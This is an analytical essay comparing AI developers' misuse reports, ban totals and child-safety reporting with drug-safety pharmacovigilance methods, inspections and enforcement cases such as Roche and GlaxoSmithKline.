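| The main user promoted REST Media, a news outlet linked to Rybar | The outlet's articles, and earlier work by outside researchers who had already made the link |
| At least some of the accounts probably originated in Russia | Nothing directly, because the account data is private |
| The main user worked on proposals for political interference in Africa, with a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the largest | Nothing so far. OpenAI itself found no matching activity on the ground |

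The first row shows the limits of what an outsider can learn from public posts. Someone who came across the six posts would see six accounts expressing similar views, which is common on X. The evidence that one author wrote them all is in OpenAI's logs. OpenAI has no obvious reason to invent the connection, but a reader who accepts it is still relying on the company. If a developer also published the generated texts that it had not found online, outsiders could search for them, and each new match would be a piece of evidence the developer hadn't picked.

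OpenAI acknowledges that it couldn't confirm how the texts got from ChatGPT to the accounts that posted them, and that those accounts also seem to have posted material its models didn't write.

The evidence supports only part of another case in OpenAI's report. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese government. One status report mentioned an unusual hashtag attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and OpenAI found small numbers of posts using it on X and two other sites. Another described spreading a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. But the estimates of hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts come from the user's own reports, and an official writing to superiors may exaggerate.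 OpenAI writes that it can't prove or disprove all of these claims.

Fraud leaves less for the public to see. In one scam, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover lost money. OpenAI cites public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms, and those warnings confirm that the scam existed. The amount stolen is less certain, because OpenAI's main source was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT.

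### A million reports that nobody could use

American law requires reports of child sexual abuse material, and these go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reads them and can complain if they are useless. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains how it sorts them. A "referral" gives the police enough to act on, usually including details of the user, the image, and a possible location for the child or the offender. An "informational" report contains too little for the police to act on, or concerns an image that people have already reported many times.

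In 2025 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon AI Services. Amazon had scanned data it meant to use for training AI models and reported whatever its automated system flagged. None of Amazon's reports was actionable, according to NCMEC findings summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The reports gave no location or information about a suspect.

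Amazon says it told NCMEC in 2024 that it wouldn't have enough information to make actionable reports because the data came from third parties (Engadget, *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). The law did not require Amazon to share more, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). But NCMEC couldn't trace the material or work to have it removed without knowing where it came from.

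A worse problem with the reports emerged on April 22, 2026, when Amazon (2026) wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had opened an inquiry, that its staff had now reviewed the 1,098,047 items it had reported for 2025 and judged 99.6 per cent to be false positives. They confirmed 4,376 as abuse material, and Amazon withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. It also gave NCMEC the web addresses it had for the confirmed items, although in January it had said that it didn't have the data for an actionable report.

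Amazon later began including the reported files and their web addresses, which suggests that its earlier reports lacked them. If so, the missing information that slowed down the police also left NCMEC with no way to open the images and see that nearly all were harmless. The new figure has a similar weakness, because it comes from Amazon's own review and no outside body appears to have published a check of it.

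xAI had a different problem. It sent NCMEC more than 135,000 reports in 2025, and NCMEC at first found over 90 per cent of them unusable because they contained so little about the user. NCMEC staff visited the company and then took the matter to X Corp, after which xAI resubmitted all of its past reports with fuller details. Two smaller AI companies, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, also appear on NCMEC's list of companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence took place. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't. That is mildly reassuring, but the list covers only companies that made at least 100 reports, and it tests for location alone.

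Many reports also fail to explain what AI had to do with the offence. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counted more than 133,000 such reports in 2025, not including Amazon's, and a later version, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, raised the figure to more than 200,000. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick the reporting form's "Generative AI" box for different reasons. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had flagged just over 11,000. Some of those companies are social networks, which may not know how a user made an image, but an AI developer reporting its own model's output does know.

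The reports have since improved. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), by August 2026 Amazon had introduced human review of material from the public web before reporting it, and xAI had added names, email addresses, login addresses and, where relevant, the prompt used to make an image. These changes followed complaints from an organisation that had read the reports and pressure from a senator who published its findings. Nobody has a comparable role for threat reports. When Anthropic leaves the indicators out of a case, security researchers can complain on LinkedIn, but no one is responsible for sending the report back.

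### Fields that would make a misuse case checkable

A developer can't publish everything it knows about a case, but it could use the same headings for every case and state which ones it has left blank and why, so that readers could see the gaps. These fields would cover most of what outsiders have been unable to check:

- The dates when the activity began, when the developer noticed it, when it closed the accounts, and when it first told the authorities or victims.
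- How the case came to light, including any outside tip, and whether the investigators had read other accounts of the same operation before writing their own.
- The models and the number of accounts involved, with a few prompts and answers, edited for safety, that include some of the model's failures.
- The method behind any estimate of the AI's share of the work, including which human tasks it counts.
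- Indicators of compromise or archived copies of public posts. If the developer has shared these only in private, it could name a recipient willing to confirm having checked them.
- The grounds for naming a culprit, and how confident the developer is.
- The harm that victims or other outsiders have confirmed, listed separately from what the attackers claimed and what the developer inferred from its logs.

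## What totals and trends can show

A legislator may want to know whether AI-assisted hacking is increasing, and a company choosing a model may want to know which developer's models are misused more. Neither can find out from published cases, so people turn to totals. Drug regulators have millions of reports to count, but they have learned not to treat the totals as measures of harm, and they use the reports to answer narrower questions.

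### Why drug regulators don't read counts as rates

To calculate how often a drug causes a reaction, a regulator needs the number of reactions and the number of people who took the drug. Reporting databases undercount reactions, because most go unreported, and don't record how many people took the drug. A drug with 5,000 reports might have 50,000 users or 50 million. The FDA therefore warns people not to use its database to work out how common a reaction is.

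Even when the number of users is available from another source, a change in reporting rules can raise the reporting rate. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* compares 407,882 reports from 2012 to 2021 with the number of patients who had prescriptions outside hospital. Between 2017 and 2018, reports rose from 5.6 to 12.3 per 10,000 patients, but the rate of serious reports hardly changed. The increase came mainly from non-serious reports by consumers. European rules had required companies to forward all non-serious reports to EudraVigilance since November 2017, and the researchers think this most likely explains the increase.

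The new rule also changed who sent the reports. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) found that German reports about children almost doubled in 2018. The German authorities had forwarded 85.9 per cent of such reports up to the end of 2017, but 25.7 per cent in 2018. Someone who looked only at the total might have concluded that children's medicines had become more dangerous.

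Publicity can have an even larger effect. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie described an extreme case in the *BMJ* in 2009. New Zealand had received 14 reports about a thyroid hormone drug in 30 years. After the manufacturer changed the tablets' inactive ingredients, the country received more than 1,400 reports in 18 months, amid heavy media coverage. Some patients may have felt worse on the new tablets, but the coverage probably prompted many of the reports.

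Duplicates inflate the totals too, when nobody notices that two reports describe the same patient.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators can get round the missing number of users by asking whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a drug. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, compares that share with the event's share of the reports on all other drugs:

PRR = (reports of the event with this drug ÷ all reports on this drug) ÷ (reports of the event with other drugs ÷ all reports on other drugs)

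Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports on one drug, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It holds 50,000 reports on all other drugs, and 100 of those mention liver failure.

PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 50,000) = 0.02 ÷ 0.002 = 10

If the drug followed the general pattern, about two of its 1,000 reports would mention liver failure. Twenty is enough to justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver or makes liver failure ten times as likely. Doctors may prescribe the drug to people whose livers are already failing.

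The ratio copes well with anything that affects all reports on a drug equally. If a new rule doubles every type of report, 40 of 2,000 will mention liver failure and the ratio will still be 10. Other distortions do change it:

- A news story about liver failure brings in 40 more reports of it. The drug now has 60 such reports out of 1,040, and the ratio rises to about 29.
- Ten of the original 20 reports are duplicates. Without them, the ratio is about 5.
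- A new rule brings in 1,000 reports of mild nausea with this drug. The ratio also falls to 5, although the drug is no safer for the liver.

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis set out the method in *Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety* in 2001. They counted a result as a signal if the ratio was at least 2, there were at least three cases, and a statistical test showed that chance was an unlikely explanation. They tried these rules on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. About 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent probably came from the patients' illnesses, and the other 17 per cent needed further evaluation. Staff then have to read the individual cases and look for better evidence, such as trials or health records that show how many people took the drug.

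### What biased reports have discovered

Despite their faults, these reports have a strong record of finding harms. In a 2016 review of the world literature in *BMC Medicine*, Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson identified 462 medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse reactions between 1953 and 2013. Case reports formed part or all of the evidence for withdrawing 330 of them, or 71 per cent.

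Reports also lead to less drastic action. Jean Lester and colleagues traced the evidence behind the safety changes that the FDA made to drug labels in 2010. Spontaneous reports were the source for 52 per cent of the changes and clinical trials for 16 per cent.

But regulators often want other evidence before they remove a drug. Rhian McNaughton, Gwenaël Huet and Saad Shakir studied the 19 drugs withdrawn from the EU market for safety reasons between 2002 and 2011 (*BMJ Open*, 2014). Case reports featured in 18 of the decisions, but 12 also cited trials or other studies with a comparison group.

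All three studies begin with harms that regulators acted on, so they can't show how many harms the reports missed or how many alarms were false. Some of the case reports came from medical journals rather than reporting systems. The process can also be slow. Onakpoya and colleagues found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal.

Spontaneous reports work best for detecting harms that are rare without the drug. A few cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis soon after patients start a new medicine will get a regulator's attention. Heart attacks are much harder to link to a drug this way, because many older patients have them anyway. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial with a placebo group showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

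Threat reports probably have the same weakness. They can reveal a new way of attacking hotel WiFi, but not whether AI has increased ordinary fraud, which was common long before chatbots.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed attempt to find a trend in AI misuse comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study left out other accounts banned for cyber misuse because they lacked enough detail to classify what the user had done.

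The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added the parts, instead of multiplying them, so that an account could still score highly when one was missing, for example when a user had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is, not how much damage it did.

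Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers only the accounts that the company caught and could classify. Of these, 560 (67.3 per cent) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

The study's most striking result is that the share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry higher risk.

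A rising share of risky accounts can't by itself show that the number of dangerous attackers has grown. Suppose the study had covered 300 accounts in the first half, 100 of them medium risk or higher, and 180 in the second half, again with 100 at that level. The share would have risen from 33 to 56 per cent with no increase in risky accounts. This could happen if, for example, automated filters began to stop simple malware requests so early that those accounts left too little detail to study.

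Some of the change is probably real. In the second half of the year, users used Claude more often for finding accounts inside a victim's network and for automated data theft, and less often for phishing and building malware. Attackers had better models as the year went on, and CrowdStrike, without relying on Anthropic's data, later found hacking groups using Claude.

But techniques changed only modestly. The most common ones stayed much the same, and the median account used 16 in both halves. A small change in behaviour could still have produced a large change in the risk categories if many accounts were close to the line between low and medium. The average scores for each half would help show whether this happened, but the researchers give only the average for the year, 46.8.

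Better detection is another possible explanation, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. Anthropic's classifiers help find the accounts and also feed into the risk score. An improved classifier could therefore bring more dangerous accounts into the study and raise the score for the same behaviour.

The investigators' priorities may have changed as well. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, near the middle of the study period. Its staff might have spent the following months looking for similar operations and documenting them closely, which would have made those accounts more likely to qualify for the study. Anthropic has published nothing that confirms or rules this out.

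The study uses shares instead of counts, which gives it some of the protection that the PRR gives drug regulators. If Anthropic had become twice as good at catching every kind of hacker, the shares would have stayed the same. But if it had become better mainly at catching the dangerous ones, their share would have risen, just as a news story about liver failure distorts the PRR for liver failure.

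Anthropic could test these explanations by running its current classifiers on its logs from early 2025, if it still has them, to see whether they pick out risky accounts it missed at the time. It could also have reviewers score a mix of old and new account summaries with the dates removed. If the newer accounts still scored higher, a real change in the attackers it catches would be more likely. Until then, the study is good evidence that some attackers use Claude during live break-ins, but weak evidence of how quickly such use is growing.

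### Anthropic's ban totals

Anthropic also publishes enforcement counts on its Transparency Hub. The company reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
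| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods. The number of people trying to do harm is very unlikely to have risen that much, and the increase has several other explanations.

The total may now include more kinds of ban than before. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its Usage Policy, which sets out forbidden uses. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on supported regions. Someone who uses Claude for homework in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it could be breaching the regions policy. The company may have banned such users all along and only later updated the description, but it doesn't say how many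 bans fall under each policy.

One person or company can also hold many accounts, so the number of bans is not a count of offenders. Resellers use networks of fake accounts to sell access to Claude in places where it is unavailable, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that managed more than 20,000 of them. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it, so a determined reseller can add thousands of bans to the total. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says that Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, then moved to a second pool of accounts after the first was banned. Anthropic can now require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Stricter checks like these would raise the total even if misuse stayed the same.

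The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled between the last two periods. This suggests that more of the bans may have been mistakes, although Anthropic may also have become more generous in reviewing appeals. Nobody can work out the overall error rate from these figures, because most banned users never appeal. Someone running 20,000 fake accounts has little reason to, and an innocent customer may switch to another chatbot instead.

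Outsiders would learn more from the share of all use that breaks the rules than from a count of bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports a share of revenue instead, from the document Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator before a planned share sale. Customers who broke its rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This figure does compare rule-breaking with total business, but because it measures revenue, a reseller with heavy traffic would count for far more than a lone user asking about weapons.

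### Why the totals can't rank developers

OpenAI's transparency page gives no total for banned accounts. The company counts networks instead, and in October 2025 it wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 since February 2024. A network may contain many accounts, and the figure covers only the networks OpenAI chose to make public, so readers can't compare it with Anthropic's millions of bans to judge which company has more misuse.

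OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are most comparable on child safety, where both companies report to NCMEC under the same law. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI's total is more than eight times as high, but it probably has more users, and it has offered tools for making images and video. The companies may also scan different parts of their services, so the higher number could even reflect a more thorough search.

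Anthropic's breakdown of its child safety reports by detection method shows that a new classifier explains only a small part of their increase. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic reported 613 items and described only one method, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Of its 2026 reports, 12,614 came from that method and 2,018 from the new classifier, which looks for images nobody has catalogued. Anthropic changed its unit from items to reports in between, but this probably matters little, since OpenAI's totals for the two are almost identical. More users, wider scanning or more offenders could explain the rest of the increase.

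The EU has tried to make such figures more uniform through its Digital Services Act, which requires online services to publish content moderation data in a standard template. Both companies do so, but Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025, while OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of 2025 and services ranging from ChatGPT to a developer forum. OpenAI warns that its data may not be comparable with other services' data or even with its own from other periods. One piece of content can count as several actions, and OpenAI records warnings under the heading for suspensions.

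### How bans can double while misuse falls

Even a perfectly consistent count would be hard to interpret without knowing how much misuse the developer catches. Suppose a developer bans 100 misusers in one year and 200 the next. If every ban is correct and each account belongs to a different person, then:

Number of misusers = bans ÷ share of misusers caught

A hypothetical developer bans 100 misusers in the first year. If it catches 20 per cent of misusers, there were 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 in total. It then improves its classifiers, catches 50 per cent and bans 200 in the second year, so there were 200 ÷ 0.5 = 400. Bans doubled even though the number of misusers fell by a fifth.

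If the service also grew from one million users to two million, the rate of misuse fell further, from 5 to 2 per 10,000 users. A newspaper that had only the ban totals would probably report that misuse had doubled. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a developer that cut its investigation team could report a reassuring fall in bans while misuse increased.

To make a trend readable, a developer would have to publish several figures alongside the total, each of which would help to test a different explanation:

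| Figure for each period | Explanation it would help to test |
|---|---|
| Active accounts and total requests | The service has grown |
| Bans by reason, with harmful use separate from location, payment fraud and failed identity checks | The rules have become wider or stricter |
| Estimated number of people or networks behind the banned accounts | A few operators are opening thousands of accounts |
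| Number of cases found by classifiers, investigators and outside tips | The developer has new sources of leads |
| Dates of changes to rules and classifiers, with counts under both the old and new methods for a few months | The method of counting has changed |
| Estimated share of misuse caught, with the method and margin of error | Detection has improved or worsened |
| Successful appeals by date of ban, and the results of rechecking a random sample of bans | More of the bans are mistakes |

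The share of misuse caught would be the hardest figure to produce, since it requires an estimate of what the developer has missed. Developers also have more reason to keep it private than any other figure. A criminal who learned that a company caught 80 per cent of malware writers but only 10 per cent of romance scammers would know that romance scams were less likely to be caught. A developer could give those details to a regulator and publish only a broad range.

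Attackers would learn much less from most of the other figures. A breakdown of the 11.4 million bans by reason would not show anyone how to avoid detection. Anthropic presumably records why it closes each account, since it has to review the decision when a user appeals.

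## Inspections and penalties

A drug regulator that wants to know why a company left a case out of its reports can send inspectors to search the company's safety database, read its call-centre notes and question the staff who handled the case. Nobody routinely does this at an AI developer. Several public authorities can now demand some of a developer's records, but none appears to have used that power to check whether a developer reports the misuse it finds.

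### How inspectors examine a drug company

MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*, the British regulator's guidance for companies, describes an inspection from start to finish. The agency chooses most of the companies it inspects based on risk. MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2018–19 lists the factors the agency considered, including how new a company's drugs are, how large and complicated its safety operation is, and what earlier inspections found.

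Other inspections follow a tip from a whistleblower, another part of the agency or a foreign regulator, and the company may get little or no warning. Inspectors usually return within 12 to 18 months if a company has a critical finding, the worst grade. Other companies have no fixed interval between inspections.

Before a routine inspection, the company sends in its master file, which describes its whole safety system. One to four inspectors then inspect the company for two to five days, on site or remotely. They interview the people who do the daily work, and either search the safety database themselves or have staff demonstrate it. They can ask for more documents at any point and change the focus of the inspection if they suspect serious breaches. The company pays a fee for the inspection.

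Inspectors may enter business premises at any reasonable time and inspect documents about the safety of medicines, and a magistrate can issue a warrant that lets them use force (Sales, 2015, *Roche Registration Ltd v The Secretary of State for Health*, Court of Appeal). In practice, the MHRA rarely arrives unannounced.

### Comparing a company's records with its reports

A company can have excellent written procedures and still leave cases out of its reports. To find those cases, inspectors need a reconciliation audit, which compares the company's raw internal records with what it reported. The most useful records are often those staff made for another purpose, such as notes of patients' questions, complaints about faulty products, and the files of programmes that help patients pay for a drug.

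Suppose a company's call centre logged 20,000 calls last year. Inspectors pick 200 at random and find that 30 callers described a possible side effect that the company had to report. They then look for those 30 cases at each later stage:

| Where inspectors look | Cases they find | What explains the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre notes | 30 | |
| The company's safety database | 27 | Call-centre staff missed three cases or didn't pass them on |
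| The regulator's database | 25 | The company recorded two cases but never sent them |
| The regulator's database, on time | 22 | The company sent three cases late |

Five of the 200 calls should have led to a report and didn't. If the rest of the log is similar:

Estimated missing reports = 5 ÷ 200 × 20,000 = 500

The sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from about 160 to 1,150. Even about 160 would need an explanation. The patients' doctors may have reported some of these cases to the regulator, so inspectors would have to check for that too.

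The method has a serious limit, because inspectors can only sample records they know about. If the company's master file omits a second call centre, the inspectors won't look at that centre's notes. An audit also can't recover a complaint that the operator never wrote down.

MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023), which covers April 2021 to March 2022, describes an inspection of a clinic taking part in a drug safety study. Inspectors checked patients' medical records against the study's database and found that staff had failed to enter a number of serious adverse events. The drug company had not noticed because it visited its clinics only at the start and end of the study. It had already sent its final study report to regulators.

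### Grades and consequences

Inspectors grade each finding as critical, major or minor. A critical finding is a problem that harms patients, may put public health at risk or seriously breaks the law. A major finding is one that could do harm or breaks the law less seriously, and a minor finding is unlikely to affect patients.

The company normally receives the report within 25 working days and has another 25 to reply. It must explain the cause of each problem, assess the effects and propose corrections with dates. A separate team at the MHRA reviews every critical finding and can pass the worst cases to a group that advises the agency's directors. The group has most often recommended an early re-inspection, and most companies had made adequate progress by then.

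The MHRA rarely punishes companies formally. Its inspectors recorded 94 critical findings between April 2012 and March 2022. It can issue an infringement notice for serious breaches, but its website lists only one, sent to Omega Pharma in October 2013. Several of the 94 findings may concern the same company, and a company that fixes its faults may not need punishing. Still, a British drug company that fails an inspection is far more likely to face further inspections and extra fees than a formal sanction.

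The public can check some of this work. The MHRA publishes yearly statistics without naming the companies and releases individual inspection reports on request. In March 2024, for example, its *FOI 24/115 Freedom of information request* (2024) supplied redacted reports on companies including Alnylam and Glenmark.

### What inspectors keep finding

In 2021–22 the MHRA carried out 32 inspections of 30 companies and found at least two problems every time.

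| | 2013–14 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 56 | 32 |
| Critical findings | 19 | 6 |
| Major findings | 192 | 72 |
| Minor or other findings | 172 | 91 |

Findings per inspection fell from 6.8 to 5.3, but this doesn't show that companies improved. In 2020–21 the MHRA changed its method to cover more of the highest-risk products and systems. Inspections became shorter and narrower, so inspectors had less chance to find unrelated faults.

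Tips seem to help inspectors find the worst problems. In 2021–22, four of the six critical findings came from the 14 inspections that followed outside information or an earlier critical finding, and the other two came from the 18 routine inspections. But tips can't fully replace routine inspections, because both critical findings from the routine inspections concerned safety studies with serious gaps in their data.

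Almost a third of findings that year concerned how companies manage known risks, for example by keeping the leaflets in drug packets up to date. A quarter concerned quality control, including delays in fixing faults that companies already knew about. Another 14 per cent concerned the handling of individual adverse reaction reports.

Some companies repeated a failing after inspectors had reported it. Inspectors gave one company a major finding for failing to send European authorities periodic safety reports for two active substances. When they returned, they found that the company had failed to send reports for four, and they raised the grade to critical. Another company kept releasing packets with outdated safety leaflets after inspectors had given it a critical finding for doing so.

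Elsewhere in Europe, national programmes accounted for more than 90 per cent of safety inspections in 2025, and the European Medicines Agency's scientific committees requested 10, according to the agency's *Key figures in 2025*. These figures suggest that Europe has at least 100 such inspections a year.

The US programme is more centralised. Specialists at the FDA's drug centre assign inspections of adverse-event reporting to field investigators, who must consult them at least two weeks before a visit under the agency's instructions (FDA, 2022). Investigators give the company a form listing any violations. The specialists also tell the industry what inspectors are finding. For example, Kothary (2020) discussed the 2019 inspections in a public webinar, *Postmarketing Drug Safety Compliance*.

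The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in early 2016 that the FDA had unreliable data on the safety problems it was tracking and the studies it had required after approval. An agency with poor records of what companies must submit will find it harder to notice when they haven't submitted it.

Contractors are another weak point. Many drug companies pay other firms to collect and process reports. After a pilot scheme, the MHRA decided it couldn't routinely inspect these firms, so it mostly checks their work when it inspects the drug companies that hire them. In the Roche case, some of the missing reports had gone to a contractor.

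### Roche's unread reports

The MHRA began a routine inspection of Roche's British headquarters in January 2012. The High Court judgment *Roche v SOS for Health* (Carr, 2014) gives the fullest public account of what followed.

The main problem was in the United States, where Genentech, a company in the Roche group, ran a programme called Access Solutions that helped patients and doctors with insurance and funding for its drugs. Contractors such as McKesson handled some of the work. Patients and doctors who contacted the programme sometimes mentioned adverse events, and the MHRA concluded that McKesson and Genentech had failed to pass these reports on. Roche sold many of the same drugs in Europe, so European regulators should have received the relevant cases.

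During the inspection, Roche identified about 80,000 reports that nobody had checked for suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency (2012) disclosed this in June and said that 15,161 of the reports concerned patients who had died. The agency also disclosed problems with about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 from clinical trials.

The number of deaths was less alarming than it looked, because the programme recorded every patient's death, whatever the cause, to manage insurance payments and stop or redirect deliveries of medicine. Roche's products included several cancer drugs, and many of the patients would have been seriously ill. But until someone read the reports, nobody could tell which deaths the drugs might have caused. Roche said its errors were unintentional, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Regulators probe Roche over drug safety reporting* (2012).

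In November 2013 the European Medicines Agency finished reviewing the missing data for 19 medicines with EU-wide licences and many others with national licences. It found no important new safety concerns and didn't change its advice to patients.

The inspection came late and didn't find everything. Fox News' *European Union clears Roche drugs after probe into lax safety reports* reports that the patient programme dated back to 1997, so some reports could have gone unread for as long as 15 years. The MHRA had been running statutory inspections for nine of those years. In mid-2013, more than a year after the inspection, Roche told regulators that Genentech had found about 1.2 million further records from the programme that might contain safety information. That was 15 times the number of unassessed reports first identified.

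The MHRA brought forward its planned re-inspection because of the new records. When inspectors returned in October and November 2013, they made two more critical findings. They reported that Roche had cooperated fully but had not been fully diligent in making the corrections it had promised.

At the same time, the European Medicines Agency was pursuing a penalty case it had opened in October 2012, apparently the first under the EU's rules on fines for breaches of drug licences. The MHRA had already decided not to refer the matter to its own enforcement staff for a possible criminal investigation.

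Roche went to court over how the re-inspection had been combined with the penalty case. Its staff had treated the re-inspection as routine and had answered questions openly, without taking legal precautions. Roche argued that the MHRA should have made it clearer that it was also gathering evidence for the penalty case. The inspectors had said at the opening meetings that parts of their report might be used in that case, but Roche's head of inspections management thought they mentioned this almost as an aside.

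The lawsuit exposed a difficulty for any inspection system. Inspectors find more when staff speak freely, but staff are less likely to do so if their answers could lead to a large fine. Inspections of AI developers, whose lawyers are already dealing with claims based on what employees knew, would have the same problem.

The penalty procedure continued slowly. The Commission sent the case back for further inquiry in 2015 and received an updated report in July 2016. In December 2017, it announced in *Pharma investigations* that it had closed the case without a penalty. It had considered the evidence and was satisfied with Roche's corrections, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*. Roche told the Commission that it accepted all the inspection findings.

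A company that had left tens of thousands of reports unread paid no EU fine, and the decision took more than five years. But the inspection did get regulators the missing data, so they could check whether patients were in danger. Without the inspection, they would probably have waited longer.

### GlaxoSmithKline's missing Avandia data

The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* describes a 2012 settlement that covered failures in the company's reports to the FDA on Avandia, a diabetes drug. Prosecutors alleged that between 2001 and 2007 the company left certain safety data out of reports that the FDA uses to spot problems with drugs already on sale. The missing data came from studies done after approval, including two that the company did because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart.

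GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty to failing to report the data. Newspapers usually give the penalty as $3 billion, but most of that had nothing to do with reporting:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine for failing to report Avandia safety data | $242.6 million |
| Criminal fine and forfeiture over Paxil and Wellbutrin, which the company had promoted for unapproved uses | $757.4 million |
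| Civil settlement over misleading claims about Avandia's safety | $657 million |
| Civil settlement over the promotion of other drugs, and payments to doctors | $1,043 million |
| Civil settlement over drug prices | $300 million |

GlaxoSmithKline's fine for not reporting made up about 8 per cent of the total. The $657 million settlement also concerned Avandia, but it covered claims about what the company had told doctors and other health professionals, not what it had withheld from the FDA. The company settled the civil claims without any finding that it was liable.

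After an inspection in 2007, the FDA sent the company a warning letter in March 2008 about omissions in its Avandia reporting. By then the earliest omissions were about seven years old, and the company pleaded guilty four years later.

This kind of omission should be easier to find than Roche's, because inspectors can check a list of the company's studies against its reports to the FDA instead of reading thousands of call notes. But someone has to make the comparison, and the company has to hand over a complete list.

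The effect of the missing data on patients is less clear. The FDA added its strongest type of warning to Avandia's label in 2007, for both heart failure and heart attacks. In 2013, after a new analysis of a large trial, it decided that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attack compared with standard diabetes drugs, and lifted most of its restrictions. The guilty plea didn't depend on that question, because GlaxoSmithKline had to report the data whether or not they showed that Avandia was dangerous.

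### What an inspector would look for at an AI developer

A reconciliation audit would work well at an AI developer, because much of what the developer knows is already in its logs. An inspector could start with every account that human reviewers had escalated as dangerous, then check which ones the developer banned, reported to the authorities or described in public.

If an inspector had done this at OpenAI in the autumn of 2025, the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account would have been on the list. The inspector could have asked, months before the attack, why OpenAI had banned her without telling the police.

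Drug inspectors check whether a company has met its legal duties. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the Canadian account, so an inspector could have questioned its judgment but could not have recorded a breach. The same would be true of most misuse, even if the inspector had full access to the logs.

### California's attorney general

Under California's SB 53, no one has the right to carry out routine inspections, and the state's Office of Emergency Services has no power to search a developer's records for incidents the developer did not report. The attorney general can sue over missing or false reports. During an investigation, the attorney general can demand documents under general state law, and can obtain more through the courts once a lawsuit begins.

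California can therefore do something like a drug regulator's triggered inspection, but it needs a reason to start. An employee might provide one, since SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the attorney general that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking SB 53's rules. Those protections would be little use to an investigator who believed the company was hiding an ordinary fraud case, because the law doesn't require the company to report one.

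### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has wider powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information. If these aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses or supplies misleading information.

The AI Office could use these powers to run a limited reconciliation audit. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years. The office could request those records and compare them with the reports it has received. It could also ask about cases the developer considered but decided not to report, which would show how the developer interprets the unclear parts of the definition.

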